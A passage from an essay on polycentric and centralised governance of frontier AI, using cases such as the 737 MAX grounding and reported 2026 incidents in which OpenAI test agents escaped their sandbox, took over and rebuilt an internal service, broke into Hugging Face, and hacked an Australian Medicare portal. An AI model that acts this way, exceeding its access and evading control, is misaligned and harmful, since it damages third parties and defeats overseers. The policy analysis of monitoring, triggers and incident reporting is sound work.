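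The number of authorities mainly affects the decision stage. Suppose ten authorities learn of a danger on the same day and act independently, each after an average of 30 days. Suppose also that the delays follow an exponential distribution, which means that an authority that hasn't acted yet is as likely to act tomorrow as it was on the first day. With ten authorities that might act, the first does so after 30/10 = 3 days on average. Nine are then left, so the second follows after another 30/9 days, and so on. The average time until the last one acts is:

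30 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 88 days

The 3-day figure applies when any one authority can stop the harm, for example by ordering a developer to switch off a model that runs only on the developer's own computers. The 88-day figure applies when all of them must act, for example when every country has to repair the same flaw in its hospitals' software. The table shows the chance of a timely decision in each case.

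| Time available | At least one of ten acts | A single authority acts | All ten act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 90% | 21% | Almost 0% |
| 30 days | Over 99.9% | 63% | 1% |
| 90 days | Over 99.9% | 95% | 60% |

Real authorities watch each other, which can speed up their responses or delay them. If the first decision prompts the other nine authorities to act within an average of 5 days each, the last acts after about 17 days instead of 88. But if nobody wants to go first, and each authority's average delay rises to 300 days until another acts, the first acts after 30 days, no sooner than a single authority deciding alone. Copying decisions also spreads mistakes, as sharing test results does.

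### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators showed in March 2019 how fast separate authorities can act. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March, killing all 157 people on board. China's regulator grounded the aircraft type the next day, and the EU's, Britain's and several others followed on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane, said on 12 March that it had no basis for a grounding. It grounded the plane on 13 March, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

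China didn't need American permission to close its own airspace, so passengers there were safe from the fault two days before the FAA acted. The other groundings probably also put pressure on the FAA, but that is hard to prove because the agency relied on new evidence.

The same regulators had been much slower after an earlier crash, when a Lion Air 737 MAX came down off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA told airlines how pilots should handle the fault but let the plane keep flying, and regulators elsewhere, who had largely relied on the FAA's certification, did the same. In the terms of the calculation, the regulators waited for a leader until a second crash prompted China's order, 133 days after the first.

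Having separate authorities also slowed the plane's return. The FAA cleared it in November 2020 and the EU in January 2021, but Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. Any one regulator can start a grounding, but full worldwide service can't resume until the last regulator lifts its ban. This bias toward caution is sensible when the danger is a fatal crash, though it makes false alarms expensive.

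The regulators also had advantages that AI authorities lack. They knew within hours that a plane had crashed and what type it was, and each already had the power to ground that type.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Nobody outside OpenAI had any such warning when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The table is based on OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

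| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet when they shouldn't have | That team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided not to stop the test | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5–7 July | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal service, rebuilt it and resumed the tests | OpenAI's responders, and the service's maker, which OpenAI told about the flaw |
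| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | After a new alert, OpenAI found the connection, told Hugging Face and stopped the test | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its models' role | The public |

Much of the intrusion took place within 13 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, so no regulator could have prevented it by reacting to the break-in itself. But the internal team's observation came about 46 days before the break-in, and the June alert 14 days before. That left enough time to stop the agents, but only people working for OpenAI knew about the warnings. The company concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond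 sooner.

Hugging Face contributed more than any government. It detected the intruders, removed them and reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agents they were. When OpenAI later found stolen credentials among its agents' files, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, which helped show that both companies were investigating the same attack. A separate organisation with its own monitoring had caught what the developer missed. But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's agents were still gaining new access inside OpenAI's network.

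Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself. Governments that want to restrict open-weight models would need to arrange another tool for defenders before an emergency.

OpenAI took longer to stop the agents than to decide to stop them. It blocked the test on 20 July, reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the model family, and stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down another version it had since found. Enforcement therefore took nine days inside a single company with full control of its models, and would be harder for an outside regulator that had to find the copies first.

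In late August OpenAI was still holding back some model work and had delayed its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company can pause quickly because it doesn't need anyone's consent, but it can resume the same way, so outsiders can't be sure that a pause will last as long as the danger.

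### What the public authorities did

European Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, although Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a blog post. But OpenAI can't have told them before 20 July, when it first linked its agents to the attack.

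The Commission also couldn't compel either company to do anything until its enforcement powers began on 2 August (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, 34 days after OpenAI's announcement. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which must be wrong, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) described the requests on 26 August. The Commission asked leading developers about security, outside testing and monitoring, and asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

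It is unclear whether the AI Act covered the attack. The Act's duty to report serious incidents applies once a developer has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage. Experts therefore doubted that the Act applied, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, but a Commission official thought it could apply if a model escaped from testing and affected the EU market.

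California had a similar gap. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the attack below the law's reporting threshold. Under that law, loss of control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Other American states used more general powers. Fifteen told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. Such inquiries may lead to penalties or better rules, but they came too late to affect this attack.

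### The Medicare portal

In the second case, the attack happened earlier but took longer to come to light. In June an OpenAI agent instructed to research medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government gave to parliament in November, to reconstruct what followed.

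| Stage | Australian dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds and records the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days at most |
| OpenAI tells the agency that runs the portal | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days at least |
| The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 10 to 15 September | 5 days |
| Total | 19 June to 15 September | 88 days |

The Australian agency, Services Australia, accounted for only 5 of the 88 days. If it had acted within an hour of OpenAI's email, the total would still have been 83 days.

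Those five days could have been shorter too. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public at 2.42 am. Staff saw the email in a daily check nearly 36 hours later, started to verify it after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. They then told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and took the portal offline the same evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the breach on 19 September. A security official explained that the agency had concentrated on verifying and fixing the flaw. That is reasonable for one portal, but it would have been a poor choice if the same agent had been active in other countries.

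The harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review found no evidence of access to patient records. If the agent had copied patient records in June and published them, nothing Australia did in September could have made them private again.

When an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government portal, Australia could close the portal, but only OpenAI could restrain the agent. Government sources thought the company had probably not broken Australian law, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, said incident reports should be prompt, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had not met these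 requirements. The government planned to introduce a bill on AI safety standards by the end of 2026.

Australian officials also had a reason to keep the incident quiet. One told a colleague that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Such an agreement lets a government prepare its announcement, but other governments with similar portals can't check their own until they hear about the problem.

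### How could reports arrive sooner?

Mandatory incident reports would help most with notification. California's law gives developers 15 days to report the incidents it covers, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If a 15-day rule had covered the Medicare breach and required OpenAI to tell the country affected, Australia would have known by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The EU's general cybersecurity law requires an early warning within 24 hours, and under an equivalent rule for AI, Australia would have known about four weeks earlier than it did.

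The report has to cross the border, because a Californian official who received it would have had no duty to tell the Australian government. It also has to reach someone who is on duty, whatever the hour. Members of the international convention on cybercrime already staff contact points around the clock, and AI authorities could do the same. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to create in September may also help, but neither country was the victim in this case.

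A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't make developers find incidents sooner. Up to 54 of the Medicare case's 88 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, which it found only through a review of billions of past runs. A developer with strict reporting duties might even prefer not to look. Reporting rules therefore need to be paired with a duty to monitor. OpenAI has asked California to require developers to monitor for serious incidents while training and testing models (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). That would cover the stage at which both of these incidents happened.

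Powers agreed in advance shorten the decision and enforcement stages. The June order against Fable 5 relied on such powers, but it came without detailed reasons. An emergency law could let an authority order a brief halt at once, which would expire unless the authority gave reasons within a few days.

### Stops that don't wait for a decision

An automatic trigger goes further by fixing the decision beforehand. OpenAI has adopted something close to one since the attack. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning behaviour by a model, and the most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, staff would have been expected to stop the 27 June test, which continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, unless they could show that it was safe. OpenAI says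 its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though it designed that monitoring knowing what had happened.

Such a rule produces many false alarms if real danger is rare. Suppose 1 test run in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99 percent of dangerous runs but also flags 1 percent of safe ones. In 100,000 runs it would flag 99 dangerous runs and 999 safe ones, so only about 9 percent of its alarms would be real. Pausing every time would still be worthwhile if each dangerous run it stopped would have done more than about 11 times as much harm as a pause does. But staff who see about ten false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss them, and a developer that loses a day of work to each pause has a reason to make the monitor less sensitive.

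People also adapt to triggers. In January 2016 China's stock exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading after a sharp fall in prices. The rule closed the markets early on two of its first four days, partly because investors rushed to sell before the halt, and the regulator then suspended it. An AI developer could similarly stop a test just short of the score that would trigger a pause. Triggers are harder to avoid if they depend on what a model does, such as connecting to a network it should not be able to reach.

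Several bodies could also hold the power to order an emergency stop, so that one inattentive or captured authority couldn't block it. Having many centres speeds up this decision the most, but it also causes more false alarms. If ten bodies each have an independent 2 percent chance per year of ordering an unnecessary stop, the chance that at least one does so is 18 percent. Requiring two of the ten to agree would reduce that to about 1.6 percent. With the delays used earlier, the second body would act after an average of 6.3 days, compared with 3 for the first.

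Waiting three extra days to reduce false alarms is reasonable if a model is still in testing and its developer can restrict it in the meantime. That is too long if the developer is about to publish the model's parameters. In that case, one body could order a halt of, say, 72 hours, which would continue only if a second body examined the evidence itself and confirmed the halt.

### Would a world body have been faster?

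A world AI agency would have had the same handicap as every government in these cases. It couldn't have acted on the warnings of May and June unless OpenAI had told it about them. In the Medicare case, it might have had more staff to read incoming messages, but it would still have needed Services Australia to close the portal.

The world has already faced this problem with nuclear power. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the International Atomic Energy Agency was almost thirty years old, but workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation before the agency did. The Soviet Union admitted the accident only afterwards, on 28 April. States adopted a convention on early notification that September.

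A world agency could save time on decisions that everyone must carry out. If it took an average of 30 days to decide and its order took effect everywhere at once, it would be faster than ten independent authorities, which need 88 days. But if any one authority could stop the harm, the ten would stop it 27 days sooner than the agency. The agency would also have only one chance to recognise a danger, whereas China could act on its own judgement after the Ethiopian crash even though the FAA disagreed.

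An agency with its own monitors inside laboratories would detect problems sooner, but so would a national regulator with the same access. If OpenAI had been required to pass the 27 June alert to any outside body with the power to stop the test, that body would have had two weeks to act before the agents reached Hugging Face.

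## Does dividing authority prevent domination by the strongest?

A body that could halt any AI project in the world within hours could also abuse that power, and nobody outside it would be strong enough to stop it. Philosophers have raised this objection to a single world authority since the eighteenth century. But dividing authority doesn't necessarily protect the weak, because powerful states and companies can also dominate a system with many centres.

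### The fear of a world tyranny

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred many separate states, even at some risk of war, to a merger of them all under one overgrown power. He thought laws lose their force as a government's range expands, and he expected such a merger to produce a "soulless despotism" that would finally collapse into anarchy. For lasting peace, he favoured a league of independent states.

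Some scholars, including Pauline Kleingeld, think Kant objected only to a world state created by force. Fang (2024) replies in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* that a state is despotic because of how it governs, whatever its origins, so Kant's warning applies to any world state. Fang finds two reasons for the warning in Kant's thought. First, rulers with foreign rivals need a strong economy, so they have to leave people some freedom, and free people learn to criticise their government. A world state would have no foreign rivals to create this pressure. Second, world affairs would be too remote from most people's lives to sustain the public debate that restrains rulers. A world parliament with as many seats as the European Parliament, 720, would have one member for about 11 million people.

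James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution, made the best-known case for dividing power. In *Federalist* No. 51 (1788) he assumed that officials would be ambitious and wanted to set their ambitions against each other. The Constitution would divide power between the states and the federal government, and then among branches within each. However, Madison was defending a stronger central government. He also argued in *Federalist* No. 10 that a large republic is safer than a small one, because it contains so many interests that no single group can easily form an oppressive majority. That argument could favour a world federation, although Madison limited it to republics of a practicable size.

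The economist Bryan Caplan added an argument about how tyrannies end, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes softened only because later leaders were no longer willing to do what was needed to keep them going. Caplan thinks these leaders changed mainly because freer countries existed next door. Senior officials could see that people there were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime could shut out the rest of the world, but it would then fall behind its rivals and might eventually lose to them. A totalitarian world state would have no freer neighbors for its officials to see and no rivals to fall behind.

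Caplan's argument depends on the rivals being free, so having several centres of power is not enough. He concedes that a world of a few totalitarian states could also be stable, as in George Orwell's *1984*, where three such states fight a permanent war that helps each keep its people loyal. An AI order dominated by two or three repressive powers would offer little protection, even if none could command the others.

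Caplan guessed that a totalitarian world government had a 5 percent chance of emerging within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries never fell, and at 25 percent if it fell to one. On these numbers, a world state would have to reduce the chance of equally bad disasters by about 25 percentage points to be worth the risk. He admitted that the figures were guesswork, so they illustrate how to make the comparison but don't settle whether a world state would be worth the risk.

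A single-issue AI agency would be much weaker than a world state, but Caplan would still worry about it. He suggested that a world environmental agency strong enough to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, and could grow into a political union. AI affects even more of the economy. But the International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for decades without becoming a government, so this growth is not inevitable.

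### Mistakes that become permanent

A world authority could do lasting damage even without a tyrant. Its founders might write a rule that was mistaken or that reflected the values of their own time, and later generations might be unable to change it. The philosopher William MacAskill calls the extreme case, in which one set of values persists for an extremely long time, value lock-in.

World trade law shows how this can happen with ordinary rules. A World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement in force since 1995 requires members to grant patents lasting at least 20 years, including on medicines. It also limited exports of cheap copies made without the patent holder's consent, which was a problem for poor countries with no drug factories. Members agreed on a temporary waiver in 2003 and a permanent amendment in 2005, but the amendment took effect only in 2017. The WTO normally decides by consensus,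 so any member can block a change. If each of its 166 members independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a correction, all would accept it only 19 percent of the time.

With separate authorities, one country can drop a bad rule and others can see what happens. But separation can also make a harmful practice permanent. For example, governments may all continue a military use of AI that each considers dangerous, because none will give it up alone.

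### What defenders of world government reply

Defenders reply that the present order is dangerous too. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* (2008), a talk given at a meeting on catastrophic risks, James Hughes said that government has its risks, but "there are also risks of anarchy".

They also point out that a constitution could limit a world government as it limits a national one. Nick Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the status quo does. Caplan agreed that a world government would probably begin as a democracy, but thought it might decay, and by then there would be no free countries outside it.

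A constitution is most likely to restrain a world government that depends on its members to enforce its decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* quotes Albert Einstein's 1946 call for a more powerful government, with a clear constitution and sole control of offensive weapons. Such a government could stop any state from starting a war, but its constitution would have to restrain the only organisation with such weapons. An AI agency without its own armed forces would be less dangerous, but it might be unable to restrain a superpower.

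The second reply is that weaker countries are already dominated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that formally independent states can have very unequal rights, burdens and powers. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as being subject to someone's power to interfere arbitrarily in your choices, whether or not they use it. By that definition, foreign users affected by the Fable 5 order were still dominated after the US government lifted it, because the government could issue another and they would have no say. Some of Pettit's followers conclude that freedom requires a global state that protects weak countries from strong ones.

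That conclusion assumes the global state would be impartial. The international relations scholar Kenneth Waltz expected a world government to pursue its own interests, as national governments do. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr feared such a government would have to rule by authoritarian means if the world's peoples didn't yet feel part of one community.

Like Bostrom, Ilya Somin objects in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* that nobody could leave a bad world government. That would be a real loss, but few people have the option of leaving their country now. Only about 4 percent of the world's population live outside the country where they were born, and moving wouldn't protect anyone from a dangerous AI model available everywhere.

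### Who chooses the forum?

When several institutions deal with the same issue, a government can take its case to the one most likely to agree with it. Cihon and colleagues describe four forms of this forum shopping: moving an issue to another body, leaving a body, creating a new one, and working in several at once to make them compete. The United States has led most of the successful examples.

In the 1970s, developing countries used the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), where they had a majority, to seek cheaper access to foreign technology. Richer countries preferred to discuss intellectual property at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a specialised UN agency. But developing countries were numerous there too, and WIPO's treaties had little enforcement. The richer countries then moved the issue, despite developing countries' protests, into the trade talks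 that created the WTO and its patent rules.

Moving intellectual property rules from WIPO to the WTO made them harder for countries to refuse. A country could stay out of a WIPO treaty and lose little else. At the WTO, intellectual property was part of a single package, so a country that rejected the patent rules would also lose the benefits of membership. A member that broke the rules could face trade sanctions. Having several forums helped the states with the largest markets, because they could choose the one where their markets gave them the most leverage.

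Weaker states and campaigners have also used forum shopping. In 1996, talks under the UN's convention on inhumane weapons failed to produce a ban on anti-personnel landmines, partly because that forum required consensus. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban elsewhere, and an international coalition of charities pressed them to join. In December 1997, 122 states signed the Ottawa Treaty. Its members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

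The United States, Russia and China never joined the Ottawa treaty banning landmines, and in 2025 five European countries that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving. The treaty still did a lot of good, because every country that gives up landmines makes some people safer. A similar treaty on the most dangerous AI research would be much less useful without the countries that do the research. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have threatened to copy the Ottawa approach, and they would have the same problem if the leading military powers stayed away.

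In the two cases, strong states could bring reluctant countries into a new forum because those countries needed access to their markets, whereas the landmine campaigners could bring in only willing countries. Counting forums would not reveal this inequality.

### The kinds of power that polycentric theory overlooks

The theory of polycentric governance has paid little attention to inequalities of power. In 2019, Morrison, Adger and colleagues argued in *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* that most studies described how a system was organised and then blamed failures on "politics" or a lack of political will. They pointed out that two systems may have the same number of centres on paper, while a few participants make most of the decisions in one of them.

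They divide power into three kinds. The table gives examples of each from their case study of Australia's Great Barrier Reef, and the last column adds likely counterparts in AI.

| Kind of power | What it consists of | On the Great Barrier Reef | In AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power by design | Formal authority to make rules and distribute resources | National law, in agreement with Queensland, requires conservation and sustainable use | The EU AI Office can demand access to a model |
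| Pragmatic power | Discretion in applying rules and checking compliance | Officials aligned with industry avoid using the rules against new threats | A contractor decides which tests to run in the few days before a release |
| Framing power | Influence over how people understand the issue | Industry groups, politicians and some media present regulation as a brake on the economy | A standards committee decides what counts as a safe model |

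Formal authority is the easiest of the three kinds of power to see, so a list of laws and institutions includes it but mostly misses the other two. Morrison and colleagues warn that having many institutions can both allow manipulation and hide it. A system may then drift, failing to adapt to new conditions, or its participants may convert it to a different goal.

Informal power can help weaker groups as well as strong ones. Under a UN scheme that pays developing countries to protect forests, local elites and foreign "carbon entrepreneurs" evaded safeguards for indigenous people and took some of the benefits. But local charities used the same scheme to obtain more secure land rights for indigenous groups.

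The paper proposes research and draws on other people's case studies, so it doesn't show how often each kind of power decides the outcome. Morrison and colleagues' most relevant suggestion for AI, also untested, is that highly decentralised systems may suit established problems, where people broadly agree on the solution and power is fairly equal. They suggest that a more centralised form of polycentric governance may work better for new problems, where there is less agreement and power is very unequal. Frontier AI is much closer to this second kind of problem.

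### Unequal voices in AI governance

A few companies in two countries have most of the capability to build frontier models, so any forum that excludes them has little control over the technology. *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024) warned that the dominance of large laboratories could entrench an imbalance between regulators and the companies they regulate. It also noted that boardroom decisions often precede and outweigh those made in parliaments.

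When world institutions are weak, powerful states and companies can end up making the rules for everyone else. At the UN's AI for Good summit in July 2026, Tomas Lamanauskas of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, said that binding global frameworks were practically unachievable for now. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that he expected countries to apply their rules beyond their borders and companies to export their policies to users everywhere. Someone in Kenya, for example, would then live under rules written in Washington, Brussels, Beijing or San Francisco.

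The same summit launched an AI for Good Global Commission with more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. It had no members from civil society or universities, and critics protested in an open letter. Civil society groups did attend the summit itself, and they lost no formal vote by being excluded from the commission, because it can't make rules. But they did lose a chance to shape the agenda, which is framing power in Morrison's terms. The charity Access Now responded with its own form of forum shopping, organising a summit called "Not AI for Good", but it has no power to make companies like Nvidia attend.

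Technical standards receive less public attention. The ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking large AI models in March 2025, and a state-backed Chinese academy leads the effort to turn it into a testing system. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs an ITU group on security standards, thinks China has prepared for this work more carefully than its rivals. Other countries could use the same open process, but only if they can spare experts for years of committee work. Poorer states often can't, because they already have too few specialists to follow every AI forum.

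### Is it harder to capture one body or many?

Regulatory capture happens when an authority starts to serve the industry it regulates. Cihon and colleagues see this danger whether authority is centralised or divided. A single world body would make lobbying cheaper by giving lobbyists one target, but having many bodies favours powerful organisations, which can afford to send people to all of them.

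They cite undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 swine flu pandemic as an example of capture. The example is disputable because an independent review in 2011 found no evidence that companies had influenced the organisation's decisions, though it criticised how the organisation handled conflicts of interest.

Whether many regulators are safer than one depends on how many of them a developer needs to capture. Suppose a developer wants to release a dangerous model that any honest regulator would refuse, and has an independent 20 percent chance of capturing each regulator.

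| Approval the developer needs | One regulator | Five regulators |
|---|---|---|
| From all of them | 20% | 0.03% |
| From a majority | 20% | 6% |
| From any one of them | 20% | 67% |

Five regulators are much safer than one if each can block a model's release, but much less safe if the developer needs approval from only one of them. Selling a closed model in five markets is like the first case, because each regulator can keep the model out of its own market. Publishing an open-weight model is like the second, because one country's permission is enough.

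Having several regulators, like having several testers, would help less if they shared weaknesses. For example, all five might depend on the same company for technical evidence, or employ people who used to work there and hope to return.

### Whom can the public blame?

The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which someone has to explain and justify their conduct to others, who can question them, pass judgement and impose consequences. A vote against a failed government is the simplest example. It works only if voters know who made the decision and can remove them.

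Shared authority makes the first condition harder to meet. When many officials contribute to a policy, it is difficult to hold any of them responsible for the result, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in 1980. Irregular and four developers shared responsibility for the testing breaches of 2026, and no public authority had to approve their arrangement, so voters who were angry about it had no responsible official to vote out.

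Networks of officials can also weaken accountability. The legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter favours them over a world government because regulators from different countries can share information and coordinate enforcement without a higher authority. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she wants checks and balances to make the networks more accountable. If testing institutes in ten countries agree on a common method, each national parliament can question only its own institute.

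A world agency would make it clearer whom to blame, but it might not give people any way to act on that knowledge. The public can't vote out the UN secretary-general, for instance, because governments appoint that person, and the Security Council's five permanent members can veto candidates. If governments appointed the head of an AI agency in the same way, most people could do nothing about an official they knew had approved a disastrous model.

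Divided authority instead offers more places to contest a decision. Australians learned how their government had handled the Medicare breach because their parliament obtained the emails. American users who think ChatGPT harmed them can complain to a state attorney general even if federal officials aren't interested. Privacy and competition authorities abroad have investigated AI services under their own laws, and none of these bodies had to wait for the others to agree.

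Companies can also use the extra forums that divided authority creates, as xAI did when it sued over Colorado's AI law. An organisation with many lawyers can challenge a rule in every available forum, while an injured user may be able to afford only one.

The best balance depends on whether anyone can repair the harm. If a hiring program discriminates, a victim who can choose between a court, a regulator and a legislature has a good chance of getting a remedy from at least one of them. Later challenges help much less if a developer has released a dangerous model that nobody can recall. For decisions that can't be reversed, the law should name one authority that must decide beforehand and answer for the result, even if others can challenge its decision.

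The EU gives the Commission the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models. EU voters elect a parliament that can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote but can't dismiss only the head of the AI Office. People outside the EU can't vote in its elections, even when the Commission's decision about a model affects them.

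## Can a few world-level rules be combined with distributed control?

The EU's rules for AI models affect people in countries that had no part in making them. Rules that the affected countries had written together would be easier to justify, and the theory of polycentric governance requires some common rules. For frontier AI, the list of common rules could be short. Enforcing even a short list would require the cooperation of the United States and China, neither of which joined the main call for such a list in September 2026.

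### Why a polycentric system needs common rules

Vincent Ostrom required that a general system of rules connect the separate authorities. Aligica and Tarko (2012), in *Polycentricity: From Polanyi to Ostrom, and Beyond*, built this condition into their definition of polycentricity. They define a polycentric system as one with many centres of decision, a single system of rules that covers them, and an order that grows out of competition between the centres' ideas and methods. They reached this definition by comparing cases that scholars often call polycentric, such as science, markets, common law and constitutional democracy.

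A system with many decision-making centres but no shared rules can end in violent anarchy. But Aligica and Tarko count peaceful anarchy as polycentric, because people there follow common rules even though no one has a monopoly of force. Polycentric governance of AI would therefore need common rules but not a world police force, and states could enforce the rules themselves.

The rules also have to suit the people who live under them. Following Ostrom, Aligica and Tarko say that centres should be free to enter and leave, have their own reasons to enforce the rules, and be able to change them in an orderly way. They also identify features that bring a system closer to breakdown, including centres that each control a territory, rules written by outsiders, barriers to leaving, and information that participants keep private.

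A world agreement on frontier AI would probably have all of these weaknesses. States control territories, and developers guard secrets. Latecomers would join under rules others had written, and if any country could leave without penalty, the agreement wouldn't stop the most dangerous projects. Aligica and Tarko's analysis is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often such systems fail.

### How few rules would be enough?

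Tarko (2015), in *Polycentric Governance*, gives the common rules a purpose, which is to limit free riding and the harm that one centre's choices do to others. This suggests a test for AI. A matter needs a world-level rule only if one jurisdiction's choice can seriously harm people elsewhere and their own governments can't protect them. About four rules pass:

1. A state allows a training run above an agreed size only after checking it against a common minimum standard.
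2. A state makes the same check before anyone on its territory publishes the parameters of a model with certain dangerous capabilities.
3. A state that learns of a serious incident tells the other affected states within a fixed time.
4. Members follow an agreed procedure to change these rules.

The first two rules cover weakest-link risks, where one lax jurisdiction can expose everyone. The third would have helped Australia, which learned of the breach of its Medicare portal weeks after OpenAI had recorded it. Hiring software, school chatbots and copyright stay with national or local authorities.

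*The Digital Gorilla* proposes using treaties, standards bodies and other agreements to coordinate on existential risks, basic rights and interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together). On other matters, societies could try different balances of power between people, states, companies and AI systems. Authority could also shift to the centre temporarily when AI capabilities advance quickly and create systemic risks, then return to lower levels when central rules become too rigid.

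Including basic rights is attractive, but it would make the agreement harder to reach because governments disagree deeply about rights. Also, a state that uses AI to mistreat its own people doesn't usually prevent other states from protecting theirs. The proposal also relies on the institutions of liberal democracies with market economies, while China, one of the two countries whose consent matters most, has a different political system.

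### Three designs for the core

There are several ways to make a small core of common rules work. The table compares three of them.

| Step | Jurisdictional certification | Verification of large training runs | Coordinating committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rule | A world body, with national regulators | States, by treaty | Members, as recommendations |
| Who checks | The world body checks states, and states check companies | International inspectors check chips and records | Members report on themselves |
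| What follows a breach | Loss of trade in AI products and chips | Referral to the treaty's members or the UN Security Council | Bad publicity |
| Why outsiders might join | To get access to markets and chips | To get assurance about their rivals | To share information at low cost |

Certification leaves states to regulate companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify governments, much as some governments might license private regulators. The proposal draws on the bodies that oversee civil aviation and shipping, and on the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. The task force also assesses whether a country's system achieves defined outcomes, so good laws alone are not enough.

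A certified state would issue separate licences for each model trained with more than about 10²⁴ computing operations, for the companies that train large models, and for any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not sell computing power to unlicensed companies. A small state could ask the world body to inspect companies on its behalf while keeping the power to punish them itself.

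The numbers were examples, and they leave a gap. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 1,000 chips reach 10²⁴ operations in:

10²⁴ / (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A data centre with 900 chips would need no licence and could finish the same run in 32 days. Regulators might not find out about the run unless the company declared it.

If a state lost its certificate, members would stop importing products that contain its AI and could stop exporting chips to it. In the stricter version of the plan, a state must write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. Countries would normally rather leave the work of punishing a rule-breaker to others, but here the punishment would be the default, and they would have to act to avoid imposing it. Trager and colleagues cite research suggesting that agreements with enforcement tied to trade and finance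 law are the most likely to achieve their aims, though those agreements may also have dealt with easier problems.

The plan leaves out AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services, so a state could keep its certificate while its army trained a dangerous model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds similar exemptions across its sample, and notes that governments often regulate these uses through unpublished documents. Trager and colleagues expected serious risks to appear first in the private sector, and hoped that civilian rules would prepare the way for military ones.

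**Verification** sends inspectors to the computers themselves. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in 2023 in which chips occasionally record part of the model they are training. Developers keep records of each run, and inspectors compare those records with a sample of chips. If a company secretly used a share *f* of its declared chips and inspectors examined *k* of them at random, the chance that the sample included at least one of the misused chips would be about:

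1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

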